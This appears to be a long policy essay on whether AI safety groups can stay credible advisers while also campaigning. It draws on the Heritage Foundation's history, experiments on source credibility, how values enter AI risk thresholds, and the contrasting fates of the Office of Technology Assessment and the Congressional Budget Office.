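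The Heritage Foundation's 501(c)(4) arm, Heritage Action, began work in 2010. In Ball's *The Fall of the Heritage Foundation and the Death of Republican Ideas* (2013), the foundation's chief operating officer, Phillip Truluck, explains that politicians had felt safe ignoring good research and that the new arm could "exert a little more pressure". Heritage Action scored members of Congress on their votes and trained local volunteers to flood congressional offices with calls. In 2013 it spent half a million dollars on advertisements against 100 House Republicans who hadn't joined its campaign to defund the Affordable Care Act. The campaign helped force Republican leaders to replace their own spending bill, but the health law survived.

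The foundation's researchers bore some of the consequences. That summer Heritage Action urged Republicans to split a farm bill in two, then opposed one half. The Republican Study Committee, a conservative caucus that had worked with Heritage since the 1970s, banned the foundation from its weekly lunches. A former employee told The New Republic that congressional staff had turned away the foundation's lobbyists "because of what the folks at Heritage Action did yesterday". In The Daily Beast's *The Group too Radical for Republicans* (2015), the Republican congressman Mike Coffman said the new arm had "completely undermined the credibility of the foundation". By October of that year Heritage scholars had testified to Congress 18 times, while scholars at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) had testified 34 times.

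The testimony count has no figure from before 2010, so it can't show a decline. Several of the members who complained had low Heritage Action scores, so they had a grudge. Mick Mulvaney, who was closer to the Tea Party, told The Daily Beast that he had seen no change in the foundation's presence, and a Heritage spokesman said the arm's lobbying often created interest in the foundation's research. Jim DeMint, a former senator who took over the foundation in 2013, had his aides check research papers against the political line, which could have hurt the foundation's reputation even without a lobbying arm. Callahan, in *The Atlantic's Weird Nostalgia for Heritage's Early Years*, doubts that the research was ever as sound as this story implies.

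The evidence about what happened inside Heritage is stronger. Its leaders had never clearly settled how the foundation and Heritage Action would divide money and authority. In 2022 Luke Coffey, the foundation's lead analyst on Ukraine, backed a $40 billion aid bill. Heritage Action opposed the bill without consulting him, and Coffey says managers ordered him to delete a post supporting it, according to The Dispatch's *Partisanship Over Policy at the Heritage Foundation*. He resigned soon afterwards.

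Heritage requires its staff to agree in public, while AEI and the Cato Institute let their scholars contradict each other. Heritage's president, Kevin Roberts, told The Dispatch that his organisation needs this "one-voice policy" because it is trying to change the country. The policy makes sense for a campaign, but for a research group it meant that the lobbyists could overrule the expert whose work they were supposed to promote.

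### How separate the groups need to be

Heritage Action had its own legal identity and chief executive, and at first its own building, but it used the Heritage Foundation's name and drew on its donors. An AI policy group that wants to remain a trusted adviser would need funders who don't also pay for election campaigns. Otherwise, a campaign's donors could threaten to withdraw the adviser's funding when they dislike its research, and officials who looked at the funding would associate the adviser with the campaign even if the two were separate organizations. The adviser would also need its own board, and nobody from a campaign could be allowed to delay or edit its research.

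Spokespeople matter too, and the person who briefs a Republican office shouldn't also appear in advertisements against its member. The Center for AI Safety had to part with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, little more than two weeks after hiring him, according to Transformer. Clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs, words he later regretted. Humans First takes a different risk by speaking to both left and right itself. It employs a "Head of Left Coalition" and Bannon signed its founding document, so opponents can show either audience what it tells the other.

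The hardest part of dividing the roles may be tolerating disagreement. Leicht says the AI safety field still distrusts people who share its concerns but reject its usual politics. He tells funders to hire experienced political staff even though such people won't take orders on tactics. He expects open disagreement to weaken what he calls the "octopus charge", the accusation that one shadowy organisation is behind everything.

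The disagreement between the groups has to be genuine. If one donor creates five groups to look unconnected, the accusation that they are a single operation is true, and all five will suffer when a reporter finds out. A funder who wants separate groups has to let one publicly support a bill that another is attacking, and still renew both grants.

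## Whether advocacy costs an adviser its credibility

A group needs to keep its advisers apart from its campaigners only if campaigning makes people trust the advice less. Most people in the debate assume it does. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption on voters, civil servants and congressional staff, usually by giving everyone the same information and varying its stated source.

The results depend on the audience and on what the researchers count as credibility. A civil servant can rate a report as credible and never use it, and a congressional aide may use one mainly because it supports what their boss already wants. None of the experiments below involved an AI policy group, so applying their results to such groups takes some guesswork.

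### Voters

For *How Do Different Sources of Policy Analysis Affect Policy Preferences?*, Jacobsen surveyed 1,443 Americans in February 2017 through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read about two policies in each of five areas and chose the one they preferred. On climate change, for example, they chose between a carbon tax and a rule requiring some vehicle fuel to come from plants. Three quarters of participants also read that research had found one of the two policies more cost-effective. Jacobsen randomly attributed this research to a liberal, conservative or nonpartisan organisation, and disclosed at the end that the findings were fictional.

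People who saw no research chose the supposedly cost-effective policy 43% of the time. Research from a nonpartisan organisation raised this by 12 percentage points, compared with 6 points for a liberal organisation and 4 for a conservative one. The partisan organisations had less influence mainly because people ignored research from the other side. The table shows how many percentage points each source added among different readers.

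| Readers | Liberal source | Nonpartisan source | Conservative source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 8.9 | 13.7 | 0.2 |
| Moderates | 8.1 | 17.8 | 5.5 |
| Conservatives | 2.2 | 7.9 | 8.9 |

The three smallest effects (0.2, 2.2 and 5.5) could be due to chance. Conservatives responded about equally to research from conservative and nonpartisan organisations, but everyone else responded much less to research from the conservative one.

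This is good news for nonpartisan groups, but it isn't evidence that advocacy damages credibility. Jacobsen's nonpartisan organisation concluded that one policy was more cost-effective than the other, which is close to recommending it. It differed from the other two organisations in having no party affiliation. An open advocate with allies in both parties, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, could also claim to be nonpartisan.

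An AI policy group would have to persuade people that it is neutral, though. Jacobsen told participants that the nonpartisan organisation was politically neutral, and they had no reason to doubt it. A real group has opponents who will say its neutrality is fake.

The results also bear on Calvert's argument that advice is especially informative when an adviser goes against its usual bias. Jacobsen's research always favoured the more market-based policy, so the liberal organisation sometimes went against its usual bias. In health policy, it preferred tax credits for private insurance to government insurance. This moved liberals by about 12 points, while the same finding moved them by 1 point when it came from a conservative organisation and by about 17 when it came from a nonpartisan one. The liberal organisation was therefore much more persuasive to liberals than the conservative one, as Calvert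 would predict, but there is no sign that it was more persuasive than the nonpartisan one.

Jacobsen's participants were younger, whiter and more educated than the US population, and many people on Mechanical Turk take academic surveys regularly. Participants also stated a preference moments after reading a one-sentence finding. Voters usually hear about policy research second-hand, if at all, and may have forgotten it by election day.

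### One nonpartisan report or two partisan ones

People who want to divide the roles could reply to Jacobsen that if liberals listen to liberal organisations and conservatives to conservative ones, two partisan groups could each publish the same finding and reach both sides.

Jacobsen's estimates allow a rough test using a hypothetical 1,000 people with the same politics as the sample: 380 liberals, 260 moderates and 360 conservatives. A liberal report that reached only liberals would move 8.9% of them, or about 34 people, towards the policy. A conservative report that reached only conservatives would move about 32, bringing the total to 66. A single nonpartisan report that reached everyone would move nearly 127 people, including about 52 liberals, 46 moderates and 28 conservatives.

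Together, the two partisan reports would do about half as well as the nonpartisan one. Most of the gap comes from moderates, whom neither partisan report reached. If the liberal report reached them too, the pair would move about 87 people. Among liberals and conservatives alone, the nonpartisan report would move roughly 80 people and the pair 66, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The calculation also favors the nonpartisan report by assuming that everyone reads it. If only about half of the 1,000 people did, while each partisan report reached everyone on its own side, the two approaches would tie. That is quite possible, because a conservative group can get its report onto conservative radio and into its members' inboxes, while a careful neutral report may have no audience eager to share it.

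Jacobsen never showed anyone two reports, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a liberal and a conservative organisation would be more convincing when they agree. Joint letters like the one the Institute for Family Studies and Public Citizen signed rely on that effect. If agreement between opponents persuades moderates, the pair could do much better than 66.

### Government analysts

Civil servants who read research for a living care a great deal about who wrote it, according to Carey Doberstein's *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2016). The paper reports an experiment in which 701 policy analysts in four Canadian provincial governments rated the credibility of research summaries. The summaries covered the minimum wage and income splitting, which lets couples share income to reduce their taxes. For many of the analysts, Doberstein had randomly changed the stated author without changing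 the text.

Doberstein describes the results from the first province, British Columbia, in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* Analysts gave a minimum wage report by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, the lowest average rating of any on the subject. When other analysts saw the same text under the names of University of Toronto academics, the odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300%. When Doberstein attributed a real University of Toronto study to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, the odds of a higher rating fell by 68%.

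Changes in odds sound larger than the corresponding changes in probability. If an analyst had a one in three chance of giving the Fraser Institute's text a high rating, quadrupling the odds would raise that to two in three. If an analyst had a two in three chance of rating the Toronto study highly, a 68% fall in the odds would lower it to about 39%. These starting probabilities are only illustrative, but either change would be large for a few words at the top of a page.

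The analysts trusted academics most, then think tanks, then research-based advocacy groups such as the Canadian Labour Congress. *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) replicated and extended the experiment. This ranking is the closest thing here to direct evidence that advocacy reduces officials' trust in an adviser, but universities differ from advocacy groups in many other ways. Academics have more prestige, and other academics usually review their work before publication. Doberstein didn't compare two similar think tanks, one that endorsed bills and one that didn't. An AI research group might therefore gain more from a university's name, as CSET has, than from declining to endorse anything.

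The analysts' suspicion may also be justified. Doberstein thinks most think tank reports are fundamentally advocacy, and worries more about people treating them as primary research than about analysts dismissing them. But he suspects that the analysts trust academics too readily, since academics have biases too and may leave inconvenient results unpublished. An official who judges a report by its author's name without reading the argument will sometimes discard a good report from an advocate, even if advocates deserve less trust on average.

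These analysts work for whichever party wins the provincial election. In US AI policy, their nearest equivalents are probably career officials in federal agencies, such as those who work on chip export rules, rather than people who work for a particular politician.

### Congressional staff

Furnas, LaPira and colleagues (2023), in *More than Mere Access*, surveyed 436 congressional staffers about an imaginary request for their office's help. The researchers varied who was asking, what the person wanted and what evidence came with the request. They measured whether staffers would take a meeting, use the information and recommend that their boss take the requested position.

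Staffers were more likely to use the information, and to recommend acting on it, when it came from a think tank that shared their ideology. This was particularly true of ideological extremists and strong partisans. A clear political identity had reduced organisations' credibility with the average voter in Jacobsen's study and the analysts in Doberstein's, but here it helped them with staffers who shared their politics.

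The difference makes sense because the two groups were asked different questions. Doberstein asked civil servants to judge whether research was credible, while Furnas and colleagues asked political staff what they would do with it. A staffer who works for a conservative wants information that will help their boss make decisions and defend them. An ally's report is more likely to address the objections the boss cares about, and less likely to embarrass the boss with supporters. Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying predicts much the same behaviour.

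Jacobsen's results also look less contradictory when broken down by ideology. Conservatives responded as strongly to conservative research as to nonpartisan research. Nonpartisan research had its largest advantage among moderates, but few congressional offices share the politics of those respondents.

Staffers also thought information from aligned think tanks represented their constituents' opinions, even though think tanks don't have to consult voters before publishing. That perception would help a group like CAIP, since offices wanted to know whom it represented.

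Furnas and colleagues found that donors and lobbyists were no more likely than constituents to get a meeting. Staffers may not want to admit that donors get special treatment, so this result deserves some caution. If it is right, though, a meeting is a poor measure of influence, and CAIP's 406 meetings are weaker evidence of its standing than the fact that three offices accepted its edits.

Staff give a more conventional answer when asked directly whom they trust. In a survey of 173 congressional staffers and federal employees, 90% said they trusted the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, and 88% trusted the Congressional Research Service. According to Associations Now's *Associations, Think Tanks Have a Leg Up in Advocacy Game*, 79% trusted think tanks and 61% trusted lobbyists. The survey grouped all think tanks together, so it couldn't show whether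 staff prefer friendly ones. People can also trust the Government Accountability Office most and still use an ally's report when writing a speech.

The staff experiment gives an AI group a reason to have a clear ideology, but not necessarily to advocate, since a conservative think tank could share an office's outlook and never endorse a bill. It also doesn't favour working with only one party, because a group that Democratic staff find useful for its shared outlook would probably be less useful to Republican staff, and most AI bills will need both parties. The experiment fits best with the proposal to have separate conservative and progressive groups working on AI.

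### Taking a position on policy

In the evidence so far, sources have differed more in their politics than in their advocacy. Isolating the effect of advocacy requires keeping the expert the same and changing what the expert asks for. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University did this with a fictional climate scientist in an experiment published in 2017. Participants read a biography of "Dr. Dave Wilson" and one of his Facebook posts, according to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust?* Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* reports that the posts reflected six levels of advocacy.

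The post did not detectably harm the credibility of Wilson or his colleagues in five of the six cases, according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*. The exception was a post favouring nuclear power. Kotcher concluded that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate in certain ways, as quoted in The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*.

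The nuclear exception suggests that the position matters more than the act of taking one. People may have thought a climate scientist was straying outside the field by recommending a type of power plant, or they may have disliked nuclear power. An AI group can't assume that asking for incident reports and asking for a ban on superintelligence would affect its reputation equally.

Scientists who recommend regulation may also miss out on credibility that milder advocacy would bring. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which climate scientists wrote opinion articles. Those who suggested education campaigns gained credibility compared with those who only supplied information, but those who recommended regulation did not. They were apparently about as credible as if they had recommended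 nothing, which is a tolerable result for a group whose purpose is to get AI regulated.

Thürmer and colleagues distinguish this kind of advocacy from activism, by which they mean direct public action such as protests. In their first study, 491 Americans each read about a scientist who attended rallies and another who shared findings with the media. Participants considered the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but found the message just as persuasive. The second scientist also promised to communicate "as a neutral expert", while the activist admitted to seeing no strong divide between research and politics, so some participants may have been reacting to those statements rather than to the rallies.

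The second study, with 636 people, used a more extreme case, comparing an activist scientist who had been arrested for trying to block trains with a scientist who only did research and teaching. Participants again rated the activist as less competent and more hypocritical, and they trusted the activist's whole field less. Thürmer and colleagues call the negative effects of activism "small but reliable".

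Kotcher's experiment could easily have missed a small loss of credibility. It had 1,235 participants, so only about 200 people read each post, and a modest drop would have been hard to distinguish from chance. Advocacy may therefore reduce credibility slightly, or it may have no effect, and people may object only to protests.

Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, ran a larger experiment, with 2,856 Americans. They described a protest against oil and gas drilling that a scientist had either endorsed or joined. Joining did no more damage to the scientist's credibility than endorsing, but the experiment didn't include a scientist who did neither, so both could have damaged it. They also found little sign that the scientist's support helped the protesters' cause. For an expert considering joining a PauseAI march, the apparent lack of benefit may be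 a better reason not to go than the risk to their reputation.

A small average loss of credibility can also hide a larger loss among supporters of one party. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% of Americans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates, including 67% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans. They also cite a study of the 2017 March for Science, after which liberals viewed scientists more favourably and conservatives viewed them less favourably.

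### Endorsing a candidate

Endorsing a politician seems to damage credibility much more. In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment from the summer of 2021 that tested how 4,260 Americans reacted to learning about the endorsement. Half read a summary of it, and the other half read about *Nature*'s new visual design.

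Trump supporters who read about the endorsement became less confident that *Nature* was well informed, by 0.85 standard deviations, about six times as large as the radical flank effects that Simpson and colleagues measured. Their confidence that *Nature* was unbiased fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Biden supporters who read about it thought *Nature* slightly better informed but not clearly less biased, so the journal gained very little credibility with them compared with what it lost among Trump supporters.

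Zhang also offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants, just as the Delta variant was spreading. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who hadn't heard about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with about 23% of those who had. They were giving up information about their own health, so their reaction went beyond expressing annoyance in a survey. The endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists generally, though by much less. There was little evidence that it changed anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

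Trust fell most among people who hadn't expected the endorsement. Trump supporters who thought *Nature* was very unlikely to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were already sure it had. A group with a long record of neutrality therefore has the most to lose from its first endorsement, while a group that everyone already considers Democratic can endorse another Democrat with fairly little loss of trust. This also supports the case for separate groups, since an endorsement would be surprising from METR but not from an AI super PAC.

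Zhang thinks the results are compatible with Kotcher's, because telling people how to vote is a stronger form of advocacy than supporting a policy. That is plausible, but the experiments also differ in other ways. Kotcher's 2014 experiment used an unknown climate scientist, while Zhang's used a world-famous journal and two presidential candidates whom most participants already had strong feelings about. An endorsement in a House primary would probably provoke a weaker reaction. Zhang also didn't test what happens when an organisation endorses candidates from both parties, as CAIP did and Public First's network does. Nor did the experiment show how much trust *Nature* actually lost, since many Trump supporters may never have heard about the endorsement.

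Experts can lose credibility without endorsing anyone. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) showed 1,700 Americans profiles of fictional academics with political posts modelled on real ones, and repeated the experiment with another 2,000 people. Participants rated strongly Republican scientists 39% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic scientists 11% less credible. Moderate partisans on either side were rated 7% to 9% less credible. The penalty came mostly from participants on the opposite political side. Democrats rated Democratic and neutral scientists about equally, and Republicans generally favoured moderate Republicans.

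The same researchers asked 135 journalists to rate similar profiles. The journalists considered Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to include their opinion pieces in a newsletter. The penalties for Democratic scientists were too small to distinguish from zero, probably because many of the journalists were liberal. A conservative AI expert may therefore get a better reception from Republican offices but a worse one from newspapers.

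Alabrese and colleagues also asked 128 scientists how large they expected the penalty to be, and the scientists overestimated it. If people at AI policy groups make the same mistake, some may be keeping quiet about policy because of it.

An expert can recommend something without dividing people by party. *Endorsements vs. information* (2025) describes an October 2020 experiment in which Americans read endorsements of a future COVID vaccine. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, then the best-known federal scientist working on the pandemic, raised the share who intended to get vaccinated by 5.5 points, and the effect didn't differ by party. President Trump's endorsement lowered that share by about 9 points on average and widened the gap between the parties. Recommending a vaccine is a kind of advocacy, but many people still saw Fauci as a medical expert rather than a politician.

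The results give a nonpartisan AI group more reason to avoid supporting candidates than to avoid supporting bills, but supporting a bill could still hurt its credibility. In another part of their research, Alabrese and colleagues found that Republicans trusted economists less for sharing research with politically unwelcome findings, even when the economists gave no sign of their party.

### Years of dealings, and passing a law

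Participants in these experiments judged a source once, often from a label of only a few words. A congressional aide who has used a group's briefings for three years has much better evidence of its reliability, and may hardly care if the group endorses a bill. The experiments could therefore exaggerate how much credibility a group loses through advocacy when officials know it well.

These studies could also understate the loss of credibility. The Trump supporters who turned down *Nature*'s vaccine article lost the chance to find out whether it was accurate. An office that stops taking a group's calls won't see its later work, so even unfair distrust can last for years. Something like this may have happened to the Heritage Foundation. Counts of congressional citations of think tanks cover longer periods than any survey, but members may cite a report because they trust it or just because they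 agree with it.

Zelizer's study of briefings for state legislators comes closer to measuring real influence, because he recorded whether legislators publicly supported a bill. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* reports that they were 60% more likely to support bills he had briefed them on. He estimates the effect at one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators, which is a large relative increase because few legislators cosponsor any particular bill. The briefings were nonpartisan and technical, but most presented the bill in a positive light, so the legislators may have been responding to something between neutral analysis and advocacy.

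He compared bills he had discussed with bills he hadn't, so we don't know what would have happened if he had also asked for support. An AI policy group could test this by giving every office the same briefing on a frontier AI bill, asking a random half of them to cosponsor it, and returning six months later with a briefing on something else. If the offices it had lobbied were less willing to meet than the others, or used less of the new material, the difference would show how much asking had hurt the group's credibility. None of the researchers above ran an experiment like this.

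None of them measured whether advocacy gets a law passed either, and how much a loss of credibility matters depends on the bill. Suppose an endorsement makes ten friendly Senate offices work harder for a bill and ten sceptical offices stop reading the group's analysis. If the bill already has 55 votes and needs 60, the endorsement was probably a mistake, because the remaining votes have to come from the sceptics. If the bill has no sponsor and nobody has drafted it properly, the ten enthusiastic offices matter far more, because the bill doesn't need the sceptics' votes yet.

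## Whether a neutral reputation survives once an issue belongs to a party

An AI policy group can refuse to endorse any bill or candidate and still lose one party's trust. If Republicans come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, a Republican office may doubt anyone who works on it, even if their briefing is careful. The experiments that varied a report's named source don't show how long a neutral reputation lasts.

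Whether an adviser can be neutral is a different question from whether people will see it as neutral. A slanted group may pass as neutral for years because nobody checks its work, and people may distrust a scrupulously fair group because of who funds it.

### How values enter a technical judgement

The philosopher Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists can't keep values out of their reasoning when their mistakes would affect other people. Her argument is about inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when you accept or reject a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. That decision depends on how bad each mistake would be, which is a question about values. If wrongly accepting a hypothesis would do little harm and wrongly rejecting it would be a disaster, you should accept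 it on weaker evidence.

Douglas illustrates this with laboratory studies of whether dioxin, a toxic chemical, causes cancer in animals. A researcher who sets a strict standard of statistical significance will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real cancers. False alarms lead to unnecessary regulation, and missed cancers harm public health. A better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both errors, but in any given experiment, reducing one error increases the other.

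AI evaluators face the same choice. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model helps novices with laboratory work that could contribute to a biological weapon. Twelve of 20 novices succeed at a task with the model, compared with seven of another 20 without it. If the model were no help, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in ten. An evaluator who uses the common 5% standard would report no significant effect. One who tolerates a 20% risk of a false alarm would report that the model helps, and the developer might have to delay its release. The evaluator who chose 5% has given more weight to avoiding false alarms, even if they chose it out of habit.

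Some proposals for AI risk thresholds make this choice explicit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises erring on the side of safety when data are limited. That makes sense to someone who thinks an undetected weapons risk is much worse than a late product. A legislator who worries more about losing a technological lead to China, or about delaying new medicines, might reasonably want the opposite. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to reduce the disagreement by deriving thresholds from expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. For biological risks, though, it still lacks a key input, expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack.

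### Leaving the values to officials

An evaluator could avoid the problem by reporting a probability and letting officials decide what to do about it. If p is the probability of danger, M the harm from missing a real danger, and F the harm from a false alarm, an official should act when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or when p is greater than F / (F + M). An official who thinks a missed danger is nine times as harmful as a false alarm should act at any probability above 10%. One who thinks the two mistakes are equally harmful should wait until it passes 50%. If the evaluator reports a 20% probability, the two officials will disagree about what to do, but both can use the report.

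This is good practice, but it doesn't remove the evaluator's value judgements. Douglas points out that scientists risk error long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method, classify ambiguous data and interpret the results. An AI evaluator has to decide how many days to spend trying to elicit a model's most harmful behaviour, and whether a nearly complete set of instructions counts as dangerous. Those choices help determine whether the reported figure is 20% or 5%, and the official may never hear about them. Douglas adds that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, so scientists share responsibility for the predictable consequences of their errors.

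Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, reject the argument. They think scientists can justify their standards of evidence without social values, and that using those values would encourage wishful thinking and make disagreements harder to resolve. They also distinguish deciding that a claim is true from deciding to act on it. But they accept that a narrower version of the argument may be a problem for scientific advice to policymakers, and possibly for science done in a hurry. AI evaluators who have a few weeks to test a model before its release are often doing hurried science and advising policymakers at the same time.

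Douglas holds that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but are never evidence that something is true, so experts may not choose conclusions to suit their politics. For example, an evaluator reasons badly if they call a model dangerous because they want Congress to pass a licensing law.

An adviser can therefore treat both parties fairly even when its judgements depend on values. The evaluator in the example could publish its standard before running the trial, report that 12 novices succeeded with the model and seven without it, and explain that the result is statistically significant at the 20% level but not at the 5% level. It could ask reviewers who worry about different mistakes to check how it scored the ambiguous cases. It should apply the same standard whether the result will please supporters or opponents of regulation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues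 that setting thresholds can prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, but concedes that they involve difficult value judgements and may tempt people to produce low estimates of risk.

Technocratic neutrality requires only this kind of fairness. An evaluator goes too far if it tells officials that "safe" is a purely factual verdict, because this hides a judgement that the officials might have made differently.

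### Why both sides can find the same report hostile

Even a fair report may look biased to partisans. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed Stanford students American television coverage of the 1982 massacre of Palestinian refugees and other civilians in Beirut by a militia allied with Israel. Pro-Arab students thought the coverage favoured Israel, while pro-Israeli students who watched the same segments thought it was biased against Israel. This tendency of opposed partisans to see the same report as biased against them is now known as the hostile media effect.

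The students disagreed about what they had seen as well as whether it was fair. On average, pro-Arab students said that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable. Pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16% and 57%. Vallone and colleagues suggested that partisans may notice and remember the parts that hurt their side. Partisans may also think a balanced report is unfair because, in their view, the truth isn't balanced. Mann and Ornstein objected to neutral reporting on Congress for this second reason.

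An AI report could get the same reception. If it gives a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, a legislator who thinks the danger is obvious may see an attempt to protect the industry, and one who thinks the danger is imaginary may see alarmism. Publishing the method helps with honest doubts but may not change either reaction. Complaints from both parties don't prove that a report is neutral, since people on the left may complain that a slightly left-leaning report doesn't lean far enough.

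The effect has limits. The Stanford study used a horrifying event in a long conflict, and most disputes about AI reporting rules are less emotional. *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect* (2004), by Albert Gunther and Kathleen Schmitt, found that people with strong views on genetically modified food saw a text as hostile when they thought it was a newspaper article, but not when they thought it was a student's essay. One explanation is that people become more suspicious when a text could influence many others. If so, a neutral AI group would face less hostility in a private briefing than over a widely reported study, which is another reason to advise quietly.

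Congressional staff often look for bias too. Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool* summarises interviews with 42 staffers who worked on energy, natural resources and science between 2017 and 2019. 73% of the time, they used scientific information to support a position their office already held, and 19% of the time they used it to form a new one. In both situations, at least seven in ten called perceived bias in their sources an obstacle. These subjects are unusually polarised, so the figures may be lower elsewhere. But if a party adopts a position on AI, its offices will probably start using research the same way, leaving a neutral group with fewer undecided staff.

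### The rise and fall of the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress tried to build a neutral adviser of its own in 1972, when it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to explain science and technology to its committees. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. Its reports usually set out several policy options without recommending one, much as Pielke's honest broker would.

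The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did not begin with a reputation for neutrality, as the political scientist Bruce Bimber recounts in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996). Many Republicans suspected that Edward Kennedy, the Democratic senator who chaired its board, was using it for his own purposes. Its later directors, especially John Gibbons, who ran it from 1979 to 1993, won wider support by answering the questions committees asked and consulting both parties as they worked.

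Bimber thinks OTA became neutral more because it had to satisfy both parties than because its experts lacked opinions. A White House adviser answers to the president and can prosper by being loyal. OTA answered to many people, including committee leaders from both parties who could object to its reports or its budget. A report that pleased one side and infuriated the other would have put the office at risk.

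The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was neutral, but Congress still closed it in 1995. Republicans controlled both chambers that year for the first time in 40 years and wanted to show that they would cut Congress's own spending before anyone else's. OTA had about 200 staff and cost roughly $22 million a year. The House voted to keep a smaller version of it, with help from Republican Amo Houghton, but the Senate refused, and the office closed that September.

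Some conservatives considered OTA biased, partly because its reports had cast doubt on President Reagan's missile defense plan. Others complained that its studies were so slow that Congress had sometimes voted before they appeared. Bimber puts more weight on how few members needed the office. It mainly served committees and their leaders, and most of those leaders had been Democrats. Many of the new Republicans had never used it. Closing it also let them say they had eliminated an entire agency, which sounded better than saying they had trimmed several.

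OTA had avoided making enemies by working for everyone, but few members of Congress were willing to fight for it. Bawn and colleagues' theory of parties would predict this problem, since OTA supplied no votes, money or volunteers that it could threaten to withdraw. An AI group that both parties respect could be in the same position if it depends on a few friendly staffers or one donor.

### Why the Congressional Budget Office survived

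The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which Congress created in 1974 to estimate the costs of legislation, has angered politicians much more often than OTA did. In 1994 it decided that the premiums in President Clinton's health plan belonged in the federal budget, which made the plan look like a large expansion of government. In 2017 it estimated that a Republican bill to replace much of the Affordable Care Act would leave 24 million more people uninsured after a decade. Some House Republicans responded by trying to abolish CBO's budget analysis division, but most of the House, including many Republicans, voted against the proposal.

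CBO survived even though its structure is less balanced between the parties than OTA's was. The parties shared control of OTA's board equally. The leaders of the House and Senate choose CBO's director, so a party that controls both chambers can pick someone it likes, as Republicans did in 1995 when they appointed June O'Neill.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) was much harder for Congress to do without than the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The law requires CBO to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a committee approves, and Congress uses those estimates to enforce its budget rules. Without an official figure, each party would use its own, and they would have no agreed way to tell whether a bill broke the rules. The year Republicans closed OTA, they insisted that President Clinton use CBO's figures in his plan to balance the budget. They had complaints about CBO as well,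 but they needed its figures to use against him.

CBO also publishes hundreds of estimates a year. Each party can expect some to help it and others to hurt it, and members can compare the forecasts with what happens later. OTA published far fewer reports, on subjects as uncertain as the future of missile defence, so members had fewer chances to see it reach conclusions the other party disliked.

The comparison involves only two agencies, and luck may have played a part, since a few different Senate votes could have saved a smaller OTA. Still, it suggests that an AI adviser will be safer if a law or procedure makes both parties need its answers. For example, Congress could require an independent test result before a federal agency buys a frontier model. Officials who disliked one result would still have a reason to keep the evaluator, because they would need its next result.

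Bimber's argument also bears on where the government puts its AI experts. The main federal centre for testing AI models is in the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. FedScoop reports that a bipartisan bill to give the centre a firmer basis in law has advanced unanimously, but a centre inside the executive branch would still answer to the president. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, instead wants Congress to set up its own technical team, possibly in a revived OTA. If Bimber is right, that team would have a stronger incentive to be neutral, though it would also need enough members of Congress to depend on it.

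### The parties' own experts

Parties that stop trusting neutral experts can hire others. In the United States, party-aligned think tanks do work that formal party organisations do in most other democracies. In *Information Wars* (2020), the political scientist Edward Fagan traces these think tanks to a conservative reaction against the government agencies, universities and nonpartisan think tanks that had advised both parties since the 1920s. From the 1950s to the 1970s, the consensus these experts supported helped expand the federal government. Conservatives concluded that the experts weren't neutral in effect and built their own institutions, such as the Heritage Foundation. Democrats followed a few decades later.

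This objection is difficult for AI evaluators because their job is to find dangers, which tends to help people who want the government to prevent those dangers. Even if every finding is accurate, politicians who dislike regulation may notice that the findings usually help their opponents. Evaluators can partly answer these politicians by publishing reassuring results as prominently as alarming ones.

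Fagan begins his study with climate change. In 2008 the Republican platform supported prizes for clean technology and "market-based" ways of cutting emissions. A bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits had four Republican cosponsors and seven Democratic ones, including Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton. By 2012 the Republican platform opposed such trading systems. An economist who had studied permit trading for both parties in 2008 could have published the same results in 2012 and found that only one party still wanted them.

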